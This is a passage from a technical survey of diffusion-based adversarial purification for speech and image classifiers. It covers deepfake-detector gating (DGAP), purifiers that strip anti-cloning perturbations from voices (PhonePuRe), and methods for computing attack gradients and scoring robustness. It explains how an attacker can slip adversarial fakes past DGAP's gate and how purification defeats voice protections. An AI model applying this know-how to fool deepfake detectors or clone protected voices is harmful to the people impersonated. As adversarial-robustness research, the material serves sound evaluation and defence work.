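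t(x) = f(‖s_θ(x, t_S)‖, t*)

Here s_θ is a pretrained network's estimate of the score, whose size tends to be larger for unusual inputs. The network evaluates the score at a reference noise level t_S, and the function f raises or lowers the usual level t* based on its size. Since the score is proportional to the estimated noise, SSNI in effect sets the amount of added noise according to how noisy the input already looks.

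Sun and colleagues developed the method on images. On small photographs, the score grew steadily as they increased the attack budget from zero to 8/255 of the brightness range. In one of their examples, the standard level of 100 steps makes the classifier label a picture of a dog "frog", while 60 steps preserve the correct label. On two image datasets, adding SSNI to existing purifiers improved accuracy on clean images and under a white-box attack that Sun and colleagues describe as adaptive.

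Audio may be harder for SSNI because recordings differ greatly in background noise. Traffic or a cheap microphone could raise the score more than a faint perturbation would, and SSNI would then add extra noise to recordings that are already hard to understand. Adapting the noise level to the score also does not by itself protect against an adaptive attack. An attacker can weaken the purifier with a perturbation that keeps the score small, and can compute the gradient of the score with respect to the input as easily as that of the classifier's loss.

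### Purifying only suspicious recordings

For deepfake detection, the best purification strength for a clean recording may be zero. Kayhan and Yan build on this idea in their detector-guided purifier, DGAP. Yan also worked on WavePurifier. DGAP processes a recording v in three stages:

1. Probe: purify v lightly to get v̂, and measure the drop in the detector's "genuine" score, d = s(v) − s(v̂).
2. Gate: if d is no larger than a threshold η, send the original recording to the detector unchanged.
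3. Purify: if d exceeds η, purify the original recording strongly and send the result to the detector.

The probe resembles Kühne and colleagues' alarm but uses a detector score instead of a transcript. The gate depends on even light purification lowering an attacked fake's high score. Kayhan and Yan set η from the average and spread of d on unattacked recordings.

The purifier is an image diffusion model with 1,000 steps that works on spectrograms and reuses the input's phase. Kayhan and Yan fine-tuned it on both genuine and fake speech, since a model trained only on genuine speech might make fakes sound more genuine. They tested three detectors, and the strong setting runs 280 steps for AASIST, 300 for RawGAT-ST and 160 for Res-TSSDNet. The published running times imply a probe of about 40 steps for AASIST and 60 for the other two.

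Against oblivious attacks, DGAP reduced AASIST's equal error rate from 62% to 4% under L-infinity PGD and from 47% to 2% under the Carlini and Wagner attack. Res-TSSDNet was harder to protect, with error rates between 16% and 21% under the three attacks. DGAP raised the error on clean recordings by less than one percentage point for every detector. WavePurifier's separate settings for each band had helped with transcription but made little difference here compared with a uniform setting.

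The gate is responsible for much of this. In tests on separate development recordings, AASIST's error under L-infinity PGD was 24.4% with the strong setting applied to every recording and 9.3% when the gate chose which recordings to purify. Strong purification helps against attacked fakes but damages genuine speech, and the gate mostly avoids that damage.

The gate might be enough without the strong purifier. For AASIST, it flags 93% of attacked fakes and only 5% of unattacked recordings, so a system could reject whatever it flags. Kayhan and Yan's ablation does not include this simpler system, which would avoid 42 seconds of strong purification per flagged recording on a high-end graphics card, leaving only the six-second probe.

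Their adaptive attack targeted the whole defence, including the gate. It used BPDA with the identity in the backward pass, and EOT over eight random runs. The table compares equal error rates under this attack with those under oblivious PGD, both with an L-infinity budget of 0.005. Quantisation rounds each audio sample to a coarser value, and the band-pass filter removes very low and very high frequencies.

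| Defence | AASIST, oblivious | AASIST, adaptive | RawGAT-ST, oblivious | RawGAT-ST, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.92 | 64.17 | 21.04 | 23.33 |
| Quantisation | 4.08 | 16.67 | 9.16 | 20.00 |
| Band-pass filter | 8.75 | 23.33 | 11.71 | 14.17 |
| Uniform diffusion | 9.17 | 26.67 | 9.25 | 14.17 |
| DGAP | 4.25 | 25.00 | 4.33 | 13.33 |

DGAP's error under attack is about six times higher on AASIST and three times higher on RawGAT-ST when the attacker takes the purifier into account. Under this adaptive attack, simple quantisation beats both diffusion purifiers on AASIST. The adaptive test used only 120 fake and 120 genuine recordings, so one recording changes the error by 0.83 percentage points, and DGAP's lead over uniform diffusion on RawGAT-ST under attack is equal to one recording.

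The attack succeeded mainly by getting past the gate, which flagged only about a third of the adversarial recordings. Unflagged recordings reach the detector unchanged, so an attacker needs to satisfy just two conditions:

s(v) ≥ τ and s(v) − s(v̂) ≤ η

The first makes the detector accept the fake, and the second keeps the gate closed. Neither involves the strong purifier, so with the gate in place an attack has to survive only about 40 steps of diffusion instead of 280.

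Kayhan and Yan's attack maximises the score of the final output, but the gate's yes-or-no decision provides no gradient to steer the search below the threshold. A more direct attack would put both conditions into its loss and use real gradients through the probe. Kayhan and Yan's attack also stops after 20 steps, although RawGAT-ST needed 100 in the oblivious test. They acknowledge that more steps or more averaging could raise the error, and the 25% and 13% figures are best read as lower bounds on DGAP's error.

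### When the perturbation protects the speaker

Purification can also help an attacker. Some people add small perturbations to their recordings before publishing them, so that a voice-cloning system will produce a poor imitation. Someone who wants to clone the voice can try to purify the recording first. Here the person who adds the perturbation is the defender, and has to find one that survives the purifier.

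Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *De-AntiFake*, tested three protection methods against six cloning systems. They found that existing purifiers remove much of the protection but also distort the voice. Using few diffusion steps leaves some of the perturbation in place, while using many makes different speakers harder for the cloning system to distinguish. Losing these speaker details might not affect a keyword classifier, but a cloning system needs them.

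Their own purifier, PhonePuRe, therefore has two stages. The first is an unconditional DiffWave model, fine-tuned on sentences, that adds and removes noise as AudioPure does. The second is another diffusion model that repairs the result, conditioned on the spectrogram from the first stage and a rough version of what the sentence's spectrogram should look like. The system needs a transcript to make this rough version. It works out when each phoneme, or basic speech sound, occurs and fills that stretch with the phoneme's average spectrogram. The protection targets the speaker's identity, so the timing and order of the phonemes should be largely intact.

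The second stage needs no protected recordings for training. Fan and colleagues found that the cloning system treats clean and protected recordings similarly after the first stage. They could therefore train the second stage to turn purified clean speech back into the original and then use it on purified protected speech.

The table gives the percentage of cloned recordings that one speaker-verification system accepted as the real speaker, averaged over the cloning systems. A higher figure means the protection failed more often.

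| Protection | No purifier | DualPure | WavePurifier | AudioPure | PhonePuRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntiFake | 16.4 | 1.1 | 29.3 | 45.1 | 76.2 |
| AttackVC | 10.8 | 8.6 | 50.5 | 77.7 | 86.1 |
| VoiceGuard | 3.9 | 11.5 | 38.5 | 71.2 | 83.0 |

AudioPure alone defeats two of the three protections most of the time. DualPure often leaves the clones less convincing than no purifier at all, although it reportedly outperformed earlier purifiers on speech commands. Success on keywords therefore doesn't reliably predict whether a purifier preserves a voice. In an ablation over all three protections, PhonePuRe reached 82%, compared with 79% without the phonemes, 65% without the second (repair) stage and 37% without the first. Most of the gain over AudioPure therefore comes from the repair stage, and the phonemes add comparatively little.

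For the adaptive test, Fan and colleagues gave the protector knowledge of the purifier and computed gradients either with BPDA, averaged over up to 15 random runs, or with the adjoint method from AudioPure's evaluation, applied only through the first stage. Even when BPDA averaged 15 runs, the verification system accepted more than 80% of clones made from purified recordings, compared with 93.5% for the same protection and cloning system when the protector ignored the purifier.

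Fan and colleagues conclude that protecting a voice remains difficult even with full access to the purifier's gradients, but neither attack used those gradients in full. BPDA replaces the whole purifier with the identity, and the adjoint attack leaves out the repair stage that most distinguishes PhonePuRe from AudioPure. They also found that averaging over more runs hardly changed the result, and concluded that averaging plays a limited role. But averaging reduces only the random error in a gradient. If the identity is a poor substitute for two diffusion models, the average of 15 runs will still point in the wrong direction.

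A better gradient could help people protect their voices, but they also face a disadvantage that the test does not include. They must choose the perturbation before publishing the recording, while the person cloning the voice can use a purifier developed later.

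## Computing attack gradients through a random purifier

The adaptive tests of DGAP and PhonePuRe both left at least part of the purifier out of the gradient. Differentiating through a diffusion model takes a lot of memory, and the model's random noise changes the gradient on every run. Researchers who test image purifiers face the same two problems and have published several workarounds, some of which give the attacker far better gradients than others.

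Write ξ for all the random numbers that the purifier draws in one run, so that its output is g(x + δ; ξ). The attacker cannot predict ξ and therefore tries to raise the average loss over many draws:

E_ξ[ L(f(g(x + δ; ξ)), y) ]

To estimate the gradient of this average, the attacker draws one ξ, differentiates through the purifier as if it were deterministic, and repeats with fresh draws. The estimate can be poor because the individual gradients are inaccurate or because there are too few of them.

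### Differentiating through every step

For a single draw, the chain rule applies to a diffusion purifier just as it does to a denoiser. Let Jₙ be the Jacobian of reverse step n, and v the gradient of the loss at the purified recording. With three purification steps, the full gradient is

∇δ L = √ᾱ₃ · J₃ᵀ J₂ᵀ J₁ᵀ v

Forward noising contributes only the constant √ᾱ₃, about 0.9997 for AudioPure, because the noise doesn't depend on the recording. The noise added during the reverse steps drops out of the derivative for the same reason, although it affects the point at which the attacker evaluates each Jacobian. From the formula for a reverse step,

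Jₙ = (I − βₙ/√(1 − ᾱₙ) · Eₙ) / √(1 − βₙ)

where Eₙ is the Jacobian of the network that estimates the noise. Each step therefore needs one backward pass through that network.

Direct back-propagation computes the product exactly. The software runs the purifier forwards, stores the output of every layer at every step, and then works backwards through them. This roughly doubles the computation, but memory grows with the number of steps because each step runs the whole network again. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) gives the example of a 2 GB image model that needs up to 25 GB after five denoising steps. DiffPure takes a hundred steps on small photographs, which is far too many for this approach on ordinary hardware.

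Exact gradients can also be hard to use. Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, point out that hundreds of runs of a deep network form a computation thousands of layers deep, in which gradients can vanish or explode. They add a second loss at intermediate steps, which pushes the signal in the reverse process away from its counterpart at the same step of the forward process. This disrupts the denoising without relying on a gradient propagated all the way back from the classifier. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found that such additions weaken the attack, and that ordinary gradients work better once the attacker computes them correctly.

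### Recomputing instead of storing

Gradient checkpointing gives the same gradient as direct back-propagation in much less memory. Kang and colleagues apply it to a diffusion purifier as follows:

1. Run the purifier forwards and store only the signal after each step, not the layer outputs.
2. Load the stored input of the last reverse step and run that step again, this time keeping its layer outputs.
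3. Back-propagate through that one step, then free the memory.
4. Do the same for the step before it, and continue until the gradient reaches the original input.

With checkpointing, the attacker holds the layer outputs of only one step at a time. Each stored signal takes 64 kB for a one-second clip in 32-bit numbers. The method requires a second forward pass for each step, which adds about 50% more computation. In tests by Kang and colleagues, checkpointing handled a thousand steps with almost constant memory, while direct back-propagation on the same graphics card could not reach thirty.

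In principle, checkpointing adds no error, but Kassis and colleagues report problems in all the earlier implementations for diffusion purifiers. One problem was that a widely used equation solver rounds the time values slightly. Unless the checkpointing code allows for this, the second run queries the network at slightly different noise levels from the first.

A more serious problem affects guided purifiers, which steer the reverse process by comparing it with the original input. This gives the perturbation a second path to the output, which basic checkpointing misses because it follows only the chain of stored signals. Some recent image purifiers start from pure noise and use the input only as guidance, so a gradient without this path captures none of the input's effect on the output. The speaker-verification purifier DAP also has a second path because its network receives a spectrogram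 of the attacked recording, so an attack would have to differentiate through that spectrogram too.

Guided purifiers also require the second run to reuse the noise from the first, because the guidance can depend on it. In an ordinary purifier, fresh noise in the second run does little harm, because the stored signals fix each step's input and the added noise contributes nothing to the derivative.

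### Solving a second equation

DiffPure's designers used the adjoint method instead, and Wu and colleagues adopted it for AudioPure. It treats the reverse process as a continuous equation with a deterministic part F(x, t) and some noise. If a(t) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the signal at time t, then

da/dt = −(∂F/∂x)ᵀ a

The attacker solves this equation from the purified recording, where a(0) = v, to t*, where a(t*) is the gradient at the noisy recording. Solving it requires x(t) at each step, which the attacker has not stored, so the solver reconstructs x(t) at the same time by running the purification backwards with the same noise.

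Adding steps does not increase the memory needed, but it does increase the time, because the solver still has to run the network forwards and backwards at every step. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* describes the resulting gradient as exact in theory but dependent on the numerical solver in practice.

The error arises because a solver takes finite steps. Wu and colleagues use the Euler–Maruyama method in both directions. This method calculates each step from its starting point, which is the noisier end during purification and the cleaner end during the backward solve. The backward solve therefore gives the network a different signal and noise level, and does not retrace the purifier's path.

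When a purifier takes many small steps, the start and end of each step are nearly the same. In a hundred-step image purifier with a standard schedule, the first reverse step lowers the noise level by about 1%. AudioPure's first two reverse steps lower it by 29% and 42%, and the third lowers it to zero. Steps this large can cause much larger solver errors, although Wu and colleagues describe their gradients as accurate.

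*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* tests the adjoint method on SODEF, a non-diffusion image defence small enough for direct back-propagation. The classifier alone had 53.7% robust accuracy. With SODEF added, robust accuracy was 57.8% against attacks using adjoint gradients but only 49.3% against attacks using exact gradients. The adjoint method therefore made SODEF look like an improvement when it had made the classifier slightly less robust.

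Checkpointing takes about the same memory and time as the adjoint method and has no solver error, so there is little reason to use the adjoint method on a purifier that runs in discrete steps.

### Differentiating a simpler purifier

The surrogate method, from the same paper, applies direct back-propagation to a shorter version of the purifier. A diffusion model can remove a given amount of noise in many small steps or a few large ones. One way to take a large step is to use the network's noise estimate to guess the clean signal,

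x̂₀ = (xₙ − √(1 − ᾱₙ) · ε_θ(xₙ, n)) / √ᾱₙ

and then mix this guess with the estimated noise at any lower level. The attacker might replace a hundred steps with five and differentiate through those. The tester still judges the attack on the original purifier.

This gradient is exact for the five-step purifier, so its error depends on how closely that purifier matches the hundred-step one. Using fewer steps also makes the gradient less noisy because it involves fewer random draws. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* recommends the surrogate over the adjoint method when direct back-propagation does not fit in memory. In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) attacked DiffPure with full gradients from checkpointing and measured robust accuracy about five points lower than with the surrogate.

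BPDA with the identity requires the least computation of these methods, because the attacker uses v itself as the gradient, as if every Jₙ were the identity matrix. Sun and colleagues, who used BPDA to test SSNI, acknowledge that it ignores the purifier's effect on the gradient.

How much this matters depends on the purifier. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that blurring and JPEG compression change an image only slightly, so the identity function is a reasonable substitute. Diffusion purifiers make larger, structured changes even to clean images, and BPDA is much less effective against them.

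The identity is also a poor approximation of how a diffusion purifier changes small differences between inputs. Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, purified many slightly different versions of an image with the same fixed noise. The versions lay about 1.0 from their centre before purification and 0.24 afterwards. A purifier shrinks differences much more in some directions than in others, which misleads an attacker who uses the identity. Uniform shrinking would not, because PGD uses only the signs or the direction of the gradient.

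In an ideal version of AudioPure, for example, J₃ would halve a perturbation in a direction that the network treats as pure noise, J₂ would cut what remains to a third, and J₁ would remove the rest. A perturbation in a direction that the network treats as speech would pass through almost unchanged. BPDA gives both directions the same weight, so the attacker uses part of the perturbation budget on changes that the purifier will remove.

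Full gradients also let the attacker manipulate the denoising itself. Kassis and colleagues argue that an attack with accurate gradients works mainly by steering the noise-estimating network towards outputs that the classifier gets wrong. BPDA treats the purifier as fixed, so it cannot deliberately search for perturbations that do this.

The table compares the methods by the number of network passes they need for one random draw. The purifier has n reverse steps, and the surrogate has k steps.

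| Method | Layer outputs in memory | Forward passes | Backward passes | Source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct back-propagation | n steps | n | n | None |
| Checkpointing | 1 step | 2n | n | None if the second run matches the first |
| Adjoint | 1 step | 2n | n | Solver, especially with few large steps |
| Surrogate | k steps | k | k | Differentiates a shorter purifier |
| BPDA with the identity | None | n | 0 | Ignores the purifier's Jacobian |

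### Averaging over random draws

EOT addresses the randomness by averaging the gradients of K purifications at each PGD step:

(1/K) Σₖ ∇δ L(f(g(x + δ; ξₖ)), y)

If one gradient has standard deviation s for some audio sample, the average of K gradients has standard deviation s/√K. Averaging 20 draws instead of 1 therefore reduces the random error by a factor of 4.5, and halving the remaining error takes 80 draws.

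Suppose that the gradient for one audio sample is normally distributed across random draws, with a standard deviation five times the size of its mean. A single draw then gives L-infinity PGD the right sign 58% of the time, averaging 20 draws gives it 81% of the time, and averaging 128 gives it 99% of the time. Errors also partly cancel across PGD steps because each step uses fresh noise, so a long attack can partly compensate for using fewer draws per step.

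In Yuezhang and Wei's measurements on an image purifier, random noise contributed about 170 times as much variance to the output as attack-sized changes to the input. Li and colleagues average over 20 draws at each of 200 PGD steps. Kassis and colleagues use up to 128 draws, and say earlier tests used few draws partly because standard software purified the copies one at a time.

Measured robustness also depends on the choice of attack. AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, is the usual test for image classifiers, but it was less effective than PGD with EOT against two diffusion purifiers in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*.

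Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that different random runs may call for different perturbations, so the average gradient can work poorly on all of them. Their attack instead concentrates on the runs that are easiest to fool. Kassis and colleagues found that this also made the attack weaker than plain EOT with accurate gradients.

Yuezhang and Wei also conclude that EOT cannot remove the gradient masking caused by randomness, because the best perturbation for one noise pattern differs from the one found by following the averaged gradient. But some of this effect may not be masking. With enough draws, EOT gives the true gradient of the average loss. If no single perturbation works for most noise patterns, an attacker who cannot predict the noise faces a real obstacle that better gradients will not remove.

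### What a full-gradient audio attack would cost

Suppose a tester attacks AudioPure with 100 PGD steps and averages 20 draws at each step. Each draw runs DiffWave three times, so one clip requires 100 × 20 × 3 = 6,000 forward passes through the network and as many backward passes. Wu and colleagues timed three purification steps at about 0.92 seconds per clip. At that speed, the forward passes would take about half an hour, and the backward passes would bring the total to roughly an hour. Processing the 20 draws in parallel should make this much faster. Li and colleagues' attack on a hundred-step image purifier requires 200 × 20 × 100 = 400,000 forward passes per image, not counting those that checkpointing repeats.

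Memory should also be manageable. The attacker can compute the 20 gradients one after another and add them up, so the number of draws does not increase the memory needed. Three steps are few enough to try direct back-propagation, which would make the adjoint approximation unnecessary. An earlier evaluation of an image purifier, which Kang and colleagues use as a baseline, differentiated directly through 14 steps. If three steps of DiffWave did not fit on a graphics card, checkpointing would reduce the memory needed to that of one step.

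Checkpointing might also have solved the memory problem that Guo and colleagues had with WavePurifier, if one step of their model fit in GPU memory.

### Scoring a defence that gives different answers

A random purifier may protect a recording on one run and fail on the next, so a tester has to decide what counts as a successful attack. Let p be the chance that a single run misclassifies a particular adversarial recording.

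The simplest rule is to purify each recording once and count the errors. This models an attacker who gets one attempt, such as someone who plays a command to a voice assistant once. Kassis and colleagues call the rule statistically invalid because one run gives little information about p. That is true for any individual recording, but the error rate over a large test set is still a fair estimate of how often a single attempt succeeds. The error rate does not show how the failures are distributed across recordings. A robust accuracy of 90% could mean that one recording in ten always fails, or that every recording fails one time in ten.

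The distribution matters when the attacker can try again. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful if any of N runs fails. For S recordings, robust accuracy is then

1 − (1/S) Σⱼ maxᵢ Aᵢⱼ

where Aᵢⱼ is 1 if run i misclassifies recording j and 0 if it does not. Usually N is 10, to model a login system that blocks the user after ten attempts. A recording with p = 10% gets through at least once in ten independent submissions with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If every recording fails one time in ten, robust accuracy therefore drops from 90% to 35% under this rule. If one recording in ten always fails, it stays at 90%.

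Some systems let an attacker resubmit the same input indefinitely, so an attack with any p above zero eventually succeeds. Kassis and colleagues give spam and phishing filters as examples.

Testers who use worst-of-N scoring should score clean recordings the same way, because repeated submissions also produce errors that no attack caused. AudioPure misclassifies 3% of clean recordings. If the purifier's random noise caused all of those errors, and every recording were equally likely to be misclassified, ten submissions of a clean recording would produce at least one error 26% of the time.

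The tester should also do the N runs only after the attack has finished. Kassis and colleagues describe the *DiffHammer* test as evaluating N runs at every attack step. If the tester stops at the first failure, the attacker gets far more than N chances. An attacker with a copy of the purifier can try thousands of noise patterns offline, but an attack that succeeds against one of them may fail against the fresh noise that the real system draws. Kang and colleagues keep attacking an image after its first misclassification because one failure does not show that p is high.

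A defender can respond with a majority vote, purifying several copies of each recording and choosing the most common answer. This scoring rule models a defender with enough computing power to run the extra copies and an attacker who must succeed under typical noise, rather than retry until the noise happens to help. Voting suppresses attacks that rarely succeed but makes those that succeed on most runs more reliable. With 11 copies and two possible labels, an adversarial recording that succeeds on 10% of single runs wins the vote only 0.03% of the time, but one that succeeds on 60% wins it 75% of the time. Kassis and colleagues found that voting gave image purifiers a partial but meaningful gain. For AudioPure, 11 purifications in a row would take about ten seconds for each one-second clip.

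The harshest rule fixes the noise and reveals it to the attacker. *PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who knows the classifier, the purifier and the random-number generator. This attacker doesn't need EOT because there is only one noise pattern to defeat. Hoang and colleagues concede that the setting may be less practical, but they value it as a reliable lower bound on robust accuracy. The bound is reliable only if the attack searches thoroughly, since a weak attack can miss perturbations that would succeed even when it knows the noise. They also have an interest in this rule because their purifier is deterministic, so revealing the noise doesn't weaken it.

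Assuming that the attacker knows the noise fits a system that reuses the same random seed or has a predictable generator. A well-built system draws fresh noise for every input, so for such a system the assumption is more useful as a diagnostic. Yuezhang and Wei treat the accuracy that remains under fixed noise as genuine robustness and attribute the rest to randomness.

### Signs of gradient masking

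A tester can't easily prove that an attack has found the best perturbation, but a failing attack often leaves signs in the results. One sign is that more PGD steps or more draws do not lower accuracy, although this also happens when an attack has converged. When Li and colleagues doubled either the draws or the steps, accuracy changed by less than half a point. Wu and colleagues found that AudioPure's accuracy levelled off after 70 steps and hardly depended on the number of draws, and concluded that the attack was almost optimal. Convergence is a reasonable explanation for Li and colleagues' result, because they used full gradients. It is a less certain explanation for Wu and colleagues' result, because an attack that follows inaccurate adjoint gradients would also stop improving, and extra draws would not correct the solver's error.

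Another sign is that a larger perturbation budget does not help the attack. With no limit on the perturbation, accuracy should fall to about zero. AudioPure's accuracy fell that far at a large enough budget with five purification steps, but with ten steps it hardly changed as the budget rose eightfold.

A third warning sign, seen in Defense-GAN's results, is a black-box attack that beats a white-box one. The size of the gap can be informative even when the white-box attack wins. On Wu and colleagues' undefended classifier, PGD left accuracy 20 points lower than the query attack FAKEBOB did. On their adversarially trained classifier, the gap was 21 points (71% under PGD and 92% under FAKEBOB). With AudioPure it was only two points (84% and 86%), so access to the gradients helped the attacker very little. After ten PGD steps, AudioPure's accuracy was still 89%, so FAKEBOB was the stronger attack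 at that stage. The small final gap is a reason to repeat the test with exact gradients, although it doesn't prove that the ones used were poor.

The absence of this sign is weak evidence that an attack is sound. On small photographs, the two black-box attacks that Kang and colleagues tried left DiffPure with about 83% accuracy. The adjoint attack beat both by reducing accuracy to 71%, but a stronger white-box attack then reduced it to 47%.

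## How the robustness figures for image purifiers fell

Nie and colleagues first reported that DiffPure kept 71% accuracy under attack. Two research groups lowered this figure to 47% in 2023, and a third measured 46% in 2024. The figures for some other purifiers fell much further, in one case to zero.

Most of the tests use CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. The attacker may change each colour value by up to 8/255 of the full range, and the percentages below are robust accuracy at that L-infinity limit unless stated otherwise. The usual classifiers are two wide residual networks, the 28-layer WRN-28-10 and the larger, 70-layer WRN-70-16. Small differences between results for different classifiers mean little.

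### Better gradients and a better attack

In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim retested five existing defences against attacks. The designers of three of them, ADP, GDMP and DISCO, had treated BPDA as the strongest adaptive attack. ADP repeatedly moves the image along a learned score and adds noise. GDMP is a diffusion purifier that uses the input to guide the reverse process. DISCO predicts each clean pixel from its surroundings, using a network that is not a diffusion model.

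The table gives robust accuracy in percent under BPDA and under the stronger attacks, which used gradients through the purifier or a shorter surrogate.

| Defence | BPDA | Gradients through the purifier or a surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.45 | 46.84 |
| ADP | 66.91 | 33.48 |
| GDMP | 75.59 | 24.06 |
| DISCO | 47.18 | 0.00 |

GDMP's robustness figure fell by more than 51 points. In *NADD*, Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) attribute the drop to GDMP's guidance, which can pull the purified image so close to the attacked input that the perturbation returns. The fifth defence, SODEF, scored slightly lower than its own undefended classifier.

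DiffPure's measured robust accuracy fell furthest when better gradients were combined with a better attack. With adjoint gradients, PGD with EOT left accuracy at 74.38%, above the 71% first reported with AutoAttack. With surrogate gradients, AutoAttack lowered it to 63.60% and PGD with EOT lowered it to 46.84%. ADP's accuracy was also lower under PGD with EOT (33.48%) than under AutoAttack (59.53%). AutoAttack may have been less effective because part of it adjusts its step size according to whether the loss is still rising, and a random purifier makes the loss vary from run to run.

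Under an L2 budget of 0.5, the choice of attack mattered much less. DiffPure scored 79.45% under PGD with EOT and 81.70% under AutoAttack, and ADP scored 73.32% and 79.57%. But this budget is also much smaller than the L-infinity budget of 8/255. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so changing each by the full 8/255 gives an L2 norm of 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. The high L2 scores therefore don't show that diffusion purifiers resist L2 attacks especially well. In AudioPure's tests, by contrast, the L2 attacker had the larger budget.

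### Exact gradients through every step

Kang and colleagues reached almost the same accuracy by a different route. Their attack, DiffAttack, combines checkpointing with an extra loss that disrupts the denoising at intermediate steps:

L_dev = E[ α(t) · d(xₜ, x′ₜ) ]

Here xₜ and x′ₜ are the images at step t of the forward and reverse processes, d is the distance between them, and α(t) is a weight.

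Spreading this loss over evenly sampled steps worked better than adding it only at the beginning or end. Kang and colleagues also considered attacking classifiers placed at the intermediate steps, but a classifier trained on clean images gives poor gradients on noisy ones. Training a separate one for each noise level would take too much compute.

DiffAttack reduced DiffPure's accuracy from 71% to 47%. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, it left robust accuracy more than 10 points lower than earlier attacks did at a budget of 4/255. Kang and colleagues changed both the gradients and the loss, so the comparison with the adjoint attack doesn't show how much the extra loss contributed. Kassis and colleagues found that such additions weaken an attack with correct gradients, which suggests that the better gradients caused most of the drop.

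Li and colleagues attacked DiffPure in front of WRN-70-16, using plain PGD with exact gradients from checkpointing. They list the earlier estimates of its robustness as 81.40% with BPDA, 71.29% as first reported, and 53.52% and 51.13% in two 2023 evaluations, the second by Lee and Kim. The 46.84% in the table above and Kang and colleagues' 47% probably both come from Lee and Kim's tests with the smaller WRN-28-10.

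Li and colleagues' own attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 45.83%. DiffPure classifies about 90% of clean images correctly, so the attack lowered its accuracy by about 45 points. BPDA had lowered it by only nine, so a tester who relied on BPDA would have missed about four-fifths of the drop.

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) also uses checkpointing to compute exact gradients and PGD instead of AutoAttack, and it finds that DiffPure and GDMP both do worse than originally claimed. Li and colleagues tested 512 images, which gives a standard error of about two percentage points. Differences of a point or two between the later figures could therefore easily be noise, but the overall fall is far too large to be chance.

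Even the 46% figure may be too high. Kassis and colleagues, who built the DiffBreak attack toolkit, found faults in the earlier checkpointing code for diffusion purifiers, so gradients that testers took to be exact may have contained errors. They also object to judging a randomized purifier on a single run, as do Wang and colleagues, who designed DiffHammer.

Giving the attacker ten submissions per image would leave DiffPure's accuracy at 46% if the same images are classified correctly every time, but would cut it to 0.04% if every image has a 46% chance of being classified correctly on each run. Majority voting would not change accuracy in the first case and would probably lower it in the second, because most runs on each image would be wrong. Kassis and colleagues measured a partial gain from voting, which suggests that a fair number of attacked images are classified correctly on most runs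 but not all.

### Purifiers built in reply

Li and colleagues responded to their own result with a new purifier, ADBM. They argue that DiffPure relies on noise to make clean and attacked images nearly indistinguishable, but that an amount of noise that preserves the picture also leaves a noticeable difference. ADBM therefore trains the diffusion model to remove the perturbation δ along with the noise ε. Its loss is

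E ‖ε + cₜ δ − ε_θ(xₜ, t)‖²

The network ε_θ now has to estimate the noise plus cₜ times the perturbation. At the highest noise level, cₜ is √(ᾱ/(1 − ᾱ)), so the target is the sum of what the attacker and the forward process added, rescaled to the size of the noise. The coefficient cₜ then shrinks to zero as the reverse process approaches the finished image.

Li and colleagues generate the training perturbations with three PGD steps against the downstream classifier, whose weights stay fixed. PGD on a random purifier would normally require averaging over many noise draws. To avoid this, they draw the noise once per training step and keep it fixed while searching for δ. Fine-tuning takes about a tenth as many steps as the original training.

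ADBM thus resembles the joint fine-tuning that Joshi and colleagues used for speech, where the denoiser also learned from attacks on a frozen recogniser. When Li and colleagues used a purifier trained with WRN-70-16 on WRN-28-10 and a vision transformer, it did about as well as purifiers trained for those classifiers, although its training could easily have made it specific to one classifier.

ADBM improved modestly on DiffPure. With WRN-70-16, ADBM scored 47.7% and DiffPure 42.2%, each with a standard deviation of about two points. DiffPure scored lower than in the 45.83% test because this comparison used a faster sampler, with five reverse steps instead of a hundred. Averaged over three norms, the gain was 4.4 points. Most of the gain disappeared when Li and colleagues left out the classifier or stopped fixing the random draws during training.

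They also prove that the expected distance between the purified and clean images goes to zero as the training loss does, which is not true of DiffPure's bound. However, the loss averages over the perturbations used in training, and an attacker can look for others. The loss also cannot reach zero in practice, because the added noise destroys some of the image.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification*, tried to make purification less predictable. Each of their reverse steps replaces all the noise in the image with a fresh draw, whereas an ordinary step keeps some of it. Accuracy under PGD with EOT rose steadily as they increased the share of fresh noise. Their complete purifier also uses guidance, and they claim it beats earlier purifiers by more than 20 points under strong attack.

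More randomness also makes each gradient less reliable, so an attack with a fixed number of draws weakens even if equally good perturbations still exist. A fairer test would increase the number of draws along with the randomness until accuracy stopped falling. Zhang and colleagues apply the guidance only at every second step, partly so that attackers cannot target it specifically. A tester with full gradients would need to check whether this removes the weakness or only makes it harder to find.

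Hoang and colleagues took the opposite approach with PurSAMERE, a deterministic purifier. It searches near the input for an image x that minimises

R(x; σ) = E ‖ξ + σ · s(x + σξ; σ)‖²

Here ξ is random noise, σ is its level and s is a pretrained score network. A good network's score, multiplied by −σ, estimates ξ, so R measures how poorly the network estimates the noise added to x. This error tends to be smaller for typical images than for attacked ones. The search runs through 232 noise levels, using the same stored noise samples throughout. Each update takes the gradient at a nearby point where R is higher, which steers the search towards broad minima and away from narrow ones caused by errors in the network.

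With a WRN-28-10 classifier and a maximum L2 search distance of 3, PurSAMERE scored 85.68% on clean images and 69.08% after 20 attack steps. On a smaller test set, it scored 67.9% after 200 steps. Reducing the distance to 2 raised clean accuracy to 91.18% but lowered accuracy under attack to 48.17%. Part of the protection may come from the classifier, which Hoang and colleagues trained on both purified and ordinary images. Their method therefore loses one practical advantage of purification, which is that the downstream model needs no retraining.

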